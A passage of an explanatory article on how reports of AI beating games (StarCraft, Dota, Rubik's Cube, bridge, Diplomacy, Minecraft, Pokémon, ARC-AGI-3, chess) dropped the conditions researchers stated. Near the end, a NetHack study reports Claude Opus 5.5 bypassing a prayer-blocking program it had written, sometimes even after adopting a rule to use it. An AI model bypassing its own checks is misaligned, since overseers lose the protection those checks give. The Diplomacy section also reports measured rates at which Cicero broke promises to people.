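
That is a very strong result, and the description is accurate, but AlphaStar was a long way from being the best player. On average it was in the top 0.15% of the roughly 90,000 people ranked on the European server, so around 135 of them were rated higher.

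The paper makes a more direct comparison possible, because it reports TLO's own rating, about 6,334. In Blizzard's rating system, a player with rating $r$ beats one with rating $r'$ with a probability of roughly

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r - r'}{568}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. AlphaStar would therefore have been expected to beat TLO in about 46% of games with Protoss, 31% with Terran and 19% with Zerg. Under the fairer rules, then, the program was probably slightly weaker than a professional whom its predecessor had beaten 5–0 (though TLO had played his second race in that match). Each rating rests on only 30 games, so these percentages are rough.

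AlphaStar played anonymously, but people noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games, and DeepMind had to stop one round of testing early. Players who suspected they had met AlphaStar also published recordings. According to Korzekwa, these showed it blocking its own units in with buildings and sticking to a failing plan. He judged it capable but not superhuman.

Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* quoted Jon Dodge, an AI researcher, describing AI as "essentially" superhuman at the game. It also quoted Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs, saying that AlphaStar was the strongest ever made but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level", and that StarCraft was nowhere near solved. The ratings support Churchill's view that AlphaStar was below world champion level, though "not even close" is too strong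 for a program roughly level with a professional. DeepMind (2019) wrote in its announcement that AlphaStar played under the same conditions as human players, which leaves out that its opponents had opted in and that it used only four of the seven maps then in play.

### Why neither project went further

In November 2019, visitors to BlizzCon, the game publisher's convention, could play against AlphaStar, and so did Serral, then widely regarded as the top player in the world. Spectators reported that AlphaStar won four of the five games. They also reported that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his usual keyboard shortcuts, a serious handicap for someone who gives several commands a second from memory. Even without a handicap, an equally strong player would win at least four of five games about one time in five, so the result is only weak evidence that AlphaStar was better.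 Digital Trends (2019) nevertheless wrote that AlphaStar had "more than proven" it could dominate humans.

A convincing test would have been a long match, under full rules, against top professionals who knew what they were playing and had time to prepare. Neither system played one. OpenAI announced that it was retiring OpenAI Five as a competitor two days after the OG match, and shut it down the day after the arena closed. The company had chosen Dota 2 because it expected the game to require a big improvement in its methods. By then, it had shown that it mostly needed more computing power.

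Playing the full game would also have taken much more training. OpenAI had spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, about a fifth of the total, and the program reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match, and OpenAI had not had time to find out why.

DeepMind told Scientific American that it had completed the StarCraft II challenge. Its goal was to reach the highest league under fair conditions, which it did. Vinyals and colleagues say their test does not measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. AlphaStar played anonymously, which made its ratings trustworthy but also kept opponents from preparing for it.

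For his study, Korzekwa asked friends and colleagues in early 2019 how long it would take to build a program that saw only the screen, played at human speed and was very clearly better than the best players. Their median answer was two years. AlphaStar never met that description, since it read a list of units instead of the screen. In 2026, research papers still cited the 2019 systems as the main results for both games.

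### A smaller game with a better test

One of those papers, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), reports a more thorough test. It describes a program that plays Generals.io, a browser game in which two players spread armies over a grid and try to capture each other's base. As in StarCraft II, each player sees only the squares near their own territory. The program learned entirely from self-play, in seven days on four graphics processors.

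The rules remove most of the advantage of speed. Each player can make at most one move per half-second turn, so nobody can win by issuing forty commands in five seconds. The program still never misses a turn or clicks on the wrong square, which must help it a little.

Straka and colleagues entered one fixed version of the program in the game's public ranking for two months, where it played the standard two-player game. It won 946 of 1,147 games (82.5%) and was first in all ten weekly standings. Including games played after the two months, it beat the two highest-rated humans, Mithraaaa by 189 games to 67 and shimatetsu by 32 to 18. The community regards Mithraaaa as the best player ever.

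The researchers also define "superhuman" by criteria that readers can check. The program was first in every weekly standing and in every rating they calculated themselves, won most of its games against opponents at every level, and was significantly ahead of each of the two strongest humans. The ratings are the least certain of these criteria, because they cover every ranked game in the period and depend on how quickly a rating is allowed to change. Under five of six settings, Straka and colleagues report more than 95% confidence that their program was the strongest, but one of those five results holds only if players with fewer than 100 games are excluded.

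Mithraaaa played 256 games against the program, while OG played only two against OpenAI Five. His games are all public, so he could have studied how the program played, but he still lost almost three-quarters of them. He won 67, so the program is far from unbeatable. The paper reports no attempt to train an adversary against it, so its worst-case performance is unknown.

Generals.io is a much smaller game than StarCraft II, with a few thousand active players, and its best players have faced less competition. But the claim fits the evidence better than the ones made for StarCraft II and Dota 2. Straka and colleagues are less careful about other people's results. In their introduction, they write that OpenAI Five "reached superhuman performance in Dota 2" and do not mention the restriction to 17 heroes.

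## Was the game that was won the game in the headline?

Dota 2 with 17 heroes is still recognisably Dota 2. In other cases, a program skipped the part the game is known for, such as working out the moves that solve a Rubik's Cube or bidding in bridge. The task it did perform was often hard and sometimes new, but the headline, and sometimes the paper's own title, named the larger one.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

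In October 2019 OpenAI published a paper and a blog post, both titled "Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). The five-fingered hand held a cube and turned its faces until each side was a single colour, but it did not work out which turns to make, which is what most people would take "solving" to mean. The paper explains that existing software, the Kociemba solver, chose the turns and that the key problem was "sensing and control".

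Methods for choosing the turns already existed. Madan notes that Kociemba's method solves any cube in at most 29 moves and that later work showed 20 are always enough, if a half turn counts as one move. A neural network had also learned to find the moves a year before OpenAI's paper. The hard part was turning one face with the fingers of a single hand without dropping or jamming the cube, since a face slightly out of line blocks the faces next to it.

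The hand worked through a list of small goals. It could turn the top face much more easily than any other, so it first flipped the cube to bring the face it needed to turn to the top, then turned it 90 degrees. The network that controlled the hand trained entirely in simulation. Whenever the network did well enough, the training program widened the range of cube sizes, weights, friction and other conditions, so that the real hand would be like one more variation.

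For the test, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. The sequence had 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, or 43 goals. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one goal. The best network had ten trials with each kind of cube:

| Cube | Completed half the sequence (22 goals) | Completed all of it (43 goals) |
|---|---|---|
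| With sensors inside that report how far each face has turned | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Without sensors, tracked by cameras | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

If every goal were equally hard, the hand would need to succeed at each one about 96% of the time to complete all 43 in one attempt out of five. So it handled the cube more reliably than a 20% success rate suggests.

OpenAI's blog post *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) gives the 60% rate for "simpler scrambles" that take 15 turns to undo, and the 20% rate for a "maximally difficult" scramble that takes 26. Irpan (2019) describes the 60% as the rate for average scrambles, which is too generous. By Madan's figures, only 3% of positions can be solved in 16 moves or fewer, so a cube that needs 15 quarter turns is unusually easy. "Maximally difficult" overstates the difficulty of the other test, which used an ordinary random scramble that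 happened to contain 26 quarter turns. Akkaya and colleagues say that only about three positions need that many. The success rate for a typical cube would fall somewhere between the two, and neither rate is precise after ten trials.

The best-known critic was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports that he called the work impressive but "mischaracterized". He objected that a conventional algorithm chose the moves, the success rate was low, the cube contained sensors and the hand had not been shown to handle other objects. He suggested the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning". The Next Web reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was saddened by "bad faith criticism".

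OpenAI had a good answer to criticism of the solver. The blog post names Kociemba's algorithm, and a footnote explains that the team concentrated on perception and handling, which are still difficult for machines. Irpan, who had tried similar simulation training, thought the solver hardly mattered for robotics because it makes none of the handling easier. But he pointed out that OpenAI's video never mentions it. The narrator says "we don't tell it how the hand needs to move the cube", which viewers could easily take to mean that the network had worked out how to solve the puzzle.

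The sensors are a more serious omission. The team had rebuilt the inside of a commercial "smart" cube so that it could report the angle of each face to within about five degrees. Irpan found nothing in the blog post saying that the 60% rate depended on this cube. The post lists a cube with built-in sensors as one of several "stepping stones" towards a regular one, and a footnote says that the only modification was to cut a small piece off each centre sticker. The footnote is true of the regular cube, but the hand never completed the full sequence on that cube.

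Marcus said that the success rate for a fully scrambled cube without sensors was zero. Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, had already acknowledged that results without sensors were weaker, but he replied to this claim, "Not true Gary." The paper supports Marcus, since it reports no successes in ten trials. Zaremba may have known of successes outside those trials, and zero out of ten doesn't prove the hand could never do it.

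A robot hand reported in September 2026 was more reliable, but on a smaller puzzle. In *FINGR* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the hand solved all ten of its scrambled 2×2×2 cubes, in about 137 seconds each on average. A conventional solver again chose the moves, and the hand could put the cube down on a table to change its grip. The abstract states both the cube's size and the use of the table.

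### Bridge without the bidding

Bridge is a card game for two pairs of partners. Each deal begins with an auction, in which the players bid on how many of the 13 tricks their side will win and which suit, if any, will be trumps. Partners can't see each other's cards, so they also use their bids to tell each other what they hold. In the card play that follows, the side that won the auction tries to take the tricks it promised.

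In March 2022 the French start-up NukkAI held a bridge contest in Paris between its program, NooK, and eight world champions. NooK won by 6,147 points to 5,238, according to Pocket, which wrote that NooK had "wiped the floor" with them. But the contest left out the bidding, and NooK and the champions played against computer opponents rather than each other. They played the same role with the same cards, and the organisers compared their scores.

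Noam Brown, who had helped to build Libratus and Pluribus, objected within days and wrote that bridge "remains an unsolved challenge for A.I." Fortune (2022) quoted his two reasons for saying that AI had not beaten human champions at the game. The program didn't bid, which he called the hardest part, and it didn't play with humans, who adapt in a way that a fixed program does not.

Earlier research supports him on bidding. According to *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (2019), players at world championships differ so little in card play that bidding decides the matches. *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that programs were already competitive with professionals at card play, in a contest that also left out the bidding. So NooK made progress on card play, the part of the game where computers were already strongest.

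If champions are nearly equal at card play, NooK's result is more impressive in one way, because it scored 17% more than eight of them, a margin they could hardly achieve over one another. It is unclear how much of that margin NooK would keep against human opponents. A computer opponent with fixed habits may be easier for another program to predict, and human defenders could have changed their play once they saw how NooK used its cards.

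NukkAI also stressed how NooK works. Brogan, in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, describes it as a "white box" system, meaning people can follow its reasoning more easily than a neural network's. That may be the more useful achievement, but it does not answer either of Brown's objections. Two years after the contest, *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) said that, to its authors' knowledge, no AI had consistently outperformed top human players at bridge.

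### Winning at Diplomacy without persuading people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War, compete for "supply centres" on the map. Before each turn they negotiate in private, then all submit their moves at once. Players can't get far without allies, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero, published in *Science* in 2022, combined a system for planning moves with a language model that wrote messages to fit the plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league with five-minute turns, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. The paper's title claimed "human-level play", which fits that result. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) cites stronger claims by others,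 including the journal editor's statement that AI had "mastered" Diplomacy and the Washington Post's description of the model as "adept at negotiation and trickery".

The league results could not show whether Cicero had won by negotiating well or by choosing good moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games to find out. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. The players came from Diplomacy forums, knew they were facing a program and had ten minutes to negotiate each turn.

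Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, so a program no better than the humans would have won about 14. Such a program would still have won 20 or more only about one time in a hundred. Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than the humans did with each of the seven powers. The gap was largest with Austria, at 7.9 to 1.0, and very small with Italy, at 4.1 to 3.9.

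To measure persuasion, the researchers asked the human players to enter their planned moves before the talking began, and took Cicero's plans from its own records. They counted an attempt as successful if the other player replaced a planned move with one the sender had suggested. A trained language parser picked out the suggestions, and about four-fifths of the cases it flagged were correct.

| Who was persuading whom | Attempts that worked |
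|---|---|
| Human persuading human | 21.1% |
| Cicero persuading human | 10.9% |
| Human persuading Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero persuading Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero was about half as good as people at changing a person's mind, and it was also harder to persuade. Part of the difference may come from distrust. Players became better at identifying Cicero as a game went on, and they suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. They did so even though Cicero broke its word to people in only 0.76% of messages, while people did so to each other in 1.5%. Those two rates are uncertain, because only about half of the broken promises that the parser flagged were real. The study cannot separate how well Cicero argues from how people treat a player they think is a machine.

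The researchers also had copies of Cicero play 180 games among themselves, with three copies able to send messages and four silent. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the most useful kind of messaging added 0.2, too few to distinguish from zero. This is good evidence that Cicero gains little from messaging copies of itself, but weaker evidence about games with people, who may well turn on a neighbour who never writes back.

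Cicero's play supported the claim in its paper's title, and Wongkamjan and colleagues think its strategy is probably superhuman. But that is different from mastering Diplomacy. Most devoted players would say the game is about persuading and betraying people, and Cicero was less persuasive than ordinary forum players and betrayed people less often.

### One diamond in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players dig, build and craft tools in a randomly generated world made of blocks. Finding a diamond became a standard challenge for AI researchers because it takes a long chain of steps. A player has to cut wood, make planks and a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, use stone tools to get iron, and make an iron pickaxe to dig out the diamond. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) puts the average time for experienced players to find one at 20 minutes, or about 24,000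 mouse and keyboard actions.

DreamerV3, a program from DeepMind, learns to predict the results of its possible actions, and practises on those predictions as well as in the game. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023, published in *Nature* in 2025) reports that it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft "from scratch without human data or ...". Earlier programs had relied on recordings of human players or on a series of lessons designed for the game.

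That was a real first, but DreamerV3 did not play under the same conditions as a person. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) lists three kinds of help that it received:

- It earned rewards for progress towards the diamond.
- It could craft an item with a single command, where a person has to open a menu and arrange the ingredients.
- Blocks broke faster than normal, so it didn't have to hold down the button for as long.

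All of this makes the chain of actions shorter and much easier to find by trial and error, though it doesn't contradict the claim about human data.

Hafner and colleagues write that DreamerV3 finds diamonds "reliably", and their chart shows the share of trained agents that ever found one. This is a fair test of whether the method can discover diamonds, but it doesn't measure the chance of getting one in a given game. Suppose an agent finds a diamond in one game out of 500. Over 3,000 games of training it would almost certainly find at least one and count as a success on the chart, yet someone who watched it play a single game would probably see it fail. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes DreamerV3 as solving the diamond challenge "only occasionally".

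*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* reports success rates per game early in training, after about 10 million steps, or roughly 140 hours of play. By then DreamerV3 was collecting a log in 95% of games and making an iron pickaxe in 1.7%, but it had found no diamonds, so its diamonds must have come later. The paper's own agent, Mirror, played without the three kinds of help. It made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of 128 games and also found no diamonds.

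A later program in the Dreamer series, Dreamer 4, worked without the help but went back to human data. It learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play without practising in the game itself, and had to use a mouse and keyboard and craft through the ordinary menus. It collected diamonds, but its games lasted 60 minutes, while DreamerV3's ended after 30 minutes or at the first death.

When *Nature* published the DreamerV3 paper, the journal's own news story had a headline that began "AI masters Minecraft". The paper's title made that wording an easy step, since it includes the word "mastering" and Minecraft is one of the domains. The Minecraft experiment tested whether DreamerV3 could get a diamond, which an experienced player does in the first half hour and may then go on playing for years. It did not test whether DreamerV3 could build a house or do anything else that people play Minecraft for.

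### Who left the conditions out?

Researchers have good reasons to narrow a task. Training a network to replace the Kociemba solver would have taught OpenAI's team nothing about robot hands. Having NooK and the champions play the same cards removed most of the luck of the deal, and faster block breaking let Hafner's team study long-range planning without months of extra computing. Such a simplification is honest if researchers report it next to the result. Liang and colleagues do this by giving the size of their cubes in the abstract.

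OpenAI met this standard for the solver in the paper and the blog post, but not in the video. For the sensors, it met the standard only in the paper, which most people who heard about the hand never opened. The press was therefore not solely to blame for the inaccurate coverage. The Washington Post told readers in a headline, which The Next Web criticised, that the hand had learned to solve the puzzle by itself, "Just Like A Human". Greg Brockman said that OpenAI was contacting outlets to correct inaccurate coverage. Correcting the video would also have helped, since it could mislead viewers in the same way.

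Other outlets gave the condition in the article but not in the headline, which reaches more people. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* says the achievement is notable more for its dexterity than for solving the puzzle. INDIAai's headline said that NooK had beaten eight champions, but its article reported that the game was simplified and that the program did not play the champions head to head.

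Later retellings tend to leave out the conditions. The school magazine Science World said that strategies the AI had learned let the robot solve a cube in 20 moves, when people usually need at least 50. But working out the moves was the one part of the job the network didn't do. In 2025 a speaker biography of NukkAI's co-founder, published by the Milken Institute, a think tank, called the bridge contest a "world first" in which his AI "outperformed eight world bridge champions". The biography included a comparison with the computing power behind AlphaGo but didn't mention that the contest had no auction.

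## What does it mean when a language model finishes a video game?

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar each learned a single game. Language models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT weren't built to play games, so when one of them finishes a video game, people tend to take it as a sign of general ability. But a language model can only play through a *harness*, software that feeds it information from the game and carries out its commands, and some harnesses give far more help than others.

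### How the model plays

The simplest harness sends the model a screenshot, receives a short list of buttons in reply, presses them and takes another screenshot. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (Hu, 2026) describes one that takes about 800 lines of code. A whole game produces far more text and images than a model can take in at once, so every 20 turns Hu's harness has the model summarise its progress, then deletes the history. The model also keeps notes, which it sees on every turn. Bad notes can ruin a run. A small model that Hu tried earlier wrote "All movement directions fail" and then relied on the note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns.

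Most harnesses give the model more than screenshots. Earlier models were bad at telling floors from walls in a screenshot, so programmers read the player's exact position from the game's memory and gave it to the model as text. Some also added a map, a pathfinder or a second copy of the model to look for mistakes. Hu examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that just one gave the model only screenshots.

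### Gemini and Pokémon Blue

The usual test has been Pokémon Red and Blue, two nearly identical role-playing games from the 1990s. The player explores a region, trains creatures to fight, wins eight gym badges and finally beats the League champion. The game mostly waits for the next command, so a slow player is at little disadvantage.

David Hershey of Anthropic built Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project. He told Engadget (*Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*) that he wanted to see how Claude handled work over a very long period. In February 2025 Anthropic cited Claude's progress in Pokémon Red as evidence of improved reasoning, but that model needed about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym.

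Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished first. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, it completed Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025 after 813 hours. Hu puts a human playthrough of FireRed, a 2004 remake of the same adventure, at about 25 hours, so Gemini took more than 30 times as long. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, posted "What a finish!", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue*. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, built the harness.

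*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of that harness. The harness gave Gemini some general tips and data from the game's memory, partly laid over the screenshot. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini criticised its play. Gemini could also call on two more copies with specialised instructions, one for finding paths and one for the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the last dungeon. No conventional solver gave Gemini the answers, but a person had noticed where it would need help and written instructions for those problems.

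Zhang changed the harness during the first run. He then started a second run and left the harness unchanged, and Gemini finished in 406.5 hours without further intervention. The second run is much better evidence of what Gemini could do alone with that harness. It doesn't show how much the harness changes helped, because Zhang also used a newer version of the model.

### Claude's slower route

Claude took another year. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a LessWrong post, follows three versions:

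- Claude Opus 4.5 needed roughly 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road. It spent about 50,000 of them in one office building, where it kept ignoring the key it needed because it thought items on the ground were worthless.
- Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps but stayed there for months. It had trouble recognising the floor switches it had to push boulders onto, though viewers disagreed about whether its eyesight or its reasoning was to blame.
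- Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and it finished the game in May 2026.

The harness changed too. Opus 4.7 could zoom in on part of the screen, save screenshots for later and press more buttons in one step. Earlier versions had help that Opus 4.7 lacked, including a critic like Gemini's. These differences make step counts hard to compare, and nobody appears to have run the older models on the new harness. The post concludes that Opus 4.7 was only somewhat better than its predecessors, and that its better vision happened to remove the last obstacle.

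### Seven ways to beat Pokémon

Later models finished with less help, though not all of the announcements describe the same kind of achievement:

| Player | Game | Finished | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | May 2025 | Game data, critic, path-finding and puzzle helpers, all subject to change during the run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | 2025 | The same kinds of help, fixed in advance |
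| A later Gemini model | Blue | Early 2026 | No ready-made helpers or map, but it could write its own path-finding code |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | May 2026 | Walkable squares marked, zoom, saved screenshots |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | By June 2026 | Screenshots only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FireRed | By July 2026 | Screenshots only |
| Jev | Red | September 2026 | A list of choices, and coaching from Claude Opus 5 |

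Jev is a decision model, not a language model, and picks from options the software gives it. Downing (2026) reported in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that, according to Jev's developer, it beat the game in under a week. The article's headline also mentions that Claude coached Jev through dead ends. Without that detail, Jev would look better than Gemini, which needed more than a month, even though Jev had much less to work out for itself.

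The two screenshot-only wins are evidence against the complaint that language models could finish Pokémon only with elaborate supporting software. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had beaten FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness", whereas earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes GPT-5.6 Sol's harness as vision-only.

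Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps or the cost, so Hu tried to reproduce the start of the run. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, which cost $65.40. Hu stopped at 2,000 decisions, about a tenth of the way through the main story. This supports Anthropic's claim only for the early part of the game, and the hardest dungeons come later.

### What the model already knew

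Fable 5 could draw on knowledge of Pokémon from its training as well as on the screenshots. At turn 78 it wrote in its notes that it should collect Oak's Parcel from a shop in Viridian City, but it did not receive the parcel until turn 219. Hu's instructions had told it, in capital letters, not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. Anthropic's instructions for the Claude stream included a similar reminder, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, but a model cannot simply set aside what it learned in training.

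This knowledge also helped other models. According to the LessWrong post, the first Gemini run got much further than an early Claude model because Gemini recalled that the player had to cut down a tree to leave one city.

*The Brave Wanderer* describes how Hu tested Fable 5 without a remembered walkthrough, by giving it a fan-made Pokémon game that came out in January 2026. With the same harness and the same 2,000 decisions as in FireRed, Fable 5 made progress that would take a person 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. It walked past a building where it could heal its team, and five hours later, when it had to go there for a quest, it could not work out where the building was. It did learn the menus and battles, and after losing to a rival it wrote a plan, trained and won the rematch.

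Hu ran each game only once and notes that the new game's first maze is harder, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole difference. But two other runs fit the idea that missing knowledge slows the model down. Fable 5 never got past the first route of Pokémon Crystal in 763 turns, and Hu found that it remembered that game's region only in outline. It remembered the region in Pokémon Sapphire well, and Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that it progressed faster there than in FireRed.

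### People use guides too

One reply is that people also finish games with help. Many players got through Pokémon with a magazine or a friend who knew where to go, and they are still considered to have finished it. Human players can also see at a glance which squares are walls, so giving a model that information may only make up for its poor image recognition.

This defence supports the claim that the model finished the game, but it does little to support any claim about what the model could work out for itself, since someone who follows a walkthrough has not shown that they could find the way alone. The kind of help also matters, because marking the walls leaves nearly all the decisions to the player, while coaching the player past a dead end removes the hardest one.

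### Can a model learn a game it has never seen?

In 2026 Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues argued that the real test is learning an unfamiliar game. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that a language model facing a game it hasn't seen will meet "almost certain failure". They propose asking an AI to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without having trained on them and in about the time a person needs. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* puts that time at perhaps tens of hours.

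Results on unfamiliar puzzle games have since improved very quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games on a 64×64 grid that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to *Schema* (2026), the scoring gives more weight to later levels and penalises a player who uses more actions than the human baseline. The penalty is quadratic, so taking twice as many actions as the baseline leaves a quarter of the credit.

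The scores below are for games that the organisers keep private. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the first two, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* the next two:

| Model | Date | Score on the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mid-2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

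OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only the notes it wrote down. The second keeps the reasoning and summarises long histories. OpenAI had argued in July for both changes, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Both changes let the model remember its own thinking, as a person does without trying, but they give it no information about the games and suggest no moves. The 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of what Astra can do, although The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust it. Astra's result is also much closer to unaided play than Gemini's first Pokémon run was. Comparing the 99.9% with the 30.2% that Opus 5 scored under the standard conditions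 would be unfair. ARC Prize now publishes both results, and says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. To get the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Anyone who needed more actions or gave up would score below 100%, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%. Astra was well ahead of an ordinary first-time player, but nobody compared it with expert puzzle solvers. It cost about $340 a game, while the testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

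Some of the earlier difficulty may have come from reading the grid. *DiG-bench (2026)* turned five of the public games into short strings of text, changing some of the spatial puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of these versions.

"Almost certain failure" is therefore no longer true of unfamiliar games in general. But ARC-AGI-3 differs from the test that Togelius and his colleagues proposed. Its games are small, turn-based and deterministic. Commercial games are longer and messier, and there is little evidence on new ones. OpenAI cites one win by GPT-5.6 Sol in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ends but is the sequel to a well-documented game.

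Most of the other recent completions are of famous games. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* that the run cost $571. Portal dates from 2007, and guides to it are widely available. Astra did not finish Minecraft in a 141-hour test.

### Finishing is not the same as playing well

Pokémon is a poor test of skill because a player who loses a battle can train and try again. Slay the Spire, in which the player fights up a tower with a growing deck of cards, is a better test because the cards and enemies change every time and a defeat ends the attempt. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that the best models now win more than 90% of attempts at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. A few months earlier, the best models could barely win at all. The claim "AI beats Slay the Spire" would be true at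 either setting, but only wins at the hardest setting are strong evidence of mastery.

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is even harder for a model because it builds a new dungeon for each game. A model may know the rules from online guides, but it can't remember the route. The game's score is also misleading, because players can collect points without getting closer to winning. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder (2026)* therefore also measures progress by how often human players who got equally far went on to win, with 0% for starting the game and 100% for winning it.

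*Agent Plasticity (2026)* shows a model getting better at NetHack with practice, using notes and tools it made itself. In one early game, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 576. Prayer can save a badly hurt character, but only if the character has not prayed too recently. Opus 5.5 had written a program that blocked risky prayers, but it bypassed the program by typing the command directly, and its character died. It then added a rule to its notes to pray only through the program. In a later game, it waited until the program allowed a prayer, recovered fully and scored 25,822. These are two selected games, not averages, and a high score does not mean the model won. Even after adding the rule, the model sometimes ignored the program and its character died praying.

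## How does a claim grow as it is repeated?

Most of the claims in the earlier sections started out true and became misleading when people repeated them without a condition that the researchers had stated. One example is the story that AlphaZero learned chess in four hours and then crushed the world's best chess program. DeepMind published the results of a stricter match a year later, so we can check which parts of the story were true.

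### Where the four hours came from

The story began in December 2017, when DeepMind put online *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues). The paper reported 100 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8, a version of the program that had won the main computer chess championship in 2016. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64–36 with draws counted as half a point. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts this lead at only about 100 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 75%.

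The four-hour figure comes from training, when the team estimated AlphaZero's rating from games played at one second per move. That rating passed Stockfish's after four hours, but the version that played the match had trained for nine hours.

AlphaZero also played its training games on 5,000 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, while DeepMind used another 64 to train the network on those games. The machine that played the match had four TPUs. It would have needed about seven months to play the training games from the first four hours, and about 15 months for the full nine hours.

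In those nine hours, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself. If it played them at a steady rate, it had played about 19 million by the time it passed Stockfish. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 5,000 years to play 19 million. The four hours also don't include the work of designing the method, which DeepMind had developed for Go.

Silver and colleagues gave all these numbers in the paper, but the retellings left most of them out. *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the first report on the website Chess.com, said AlphaZero took only four hours to "learn" chess. *AlphaZero AI beats champion chess program after teaching itself in four hours*, a news article reposted on Garry Kasparov's website, turned this into four hours "to learn the rules", which DeepMind had programmed in from the start.

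The same mistake appears in the World Economic Forum's *Google's AI has mastered all the chess knowledge in history* (2017), although the article also mentions that AlphaZero started with the rules. In *Google's AI became the world's best chess player in just four hours*, a summary of a Telegraph report for The Week, O'Meara Morales wrote that AlphaZero had learned "everything there was to know about chess". Chess is still unsolved, so this is an exaggeration. The summary also understated the amount of training by giving the number of practice games as "thousands".

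*Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch* (Crowder, 2018) gave the figure of 44 million games but put them all in the first four hours. The chess site chess24 correctly wrote "4 hours (of 9 in total)".

### Did the objections to the match hold up?

Chess players and programmers objected to the match within days. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, quoted Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, at length. Romstad complained that each program had a fixed minute per move, so Stockfish could not spend longer on critical positions. He also said that this version of Stockfish was a year old, ran more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested, and had too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed. He expected many more draws under normal conditions, and called the four-hour training figure "highly misleading" given the hardware.

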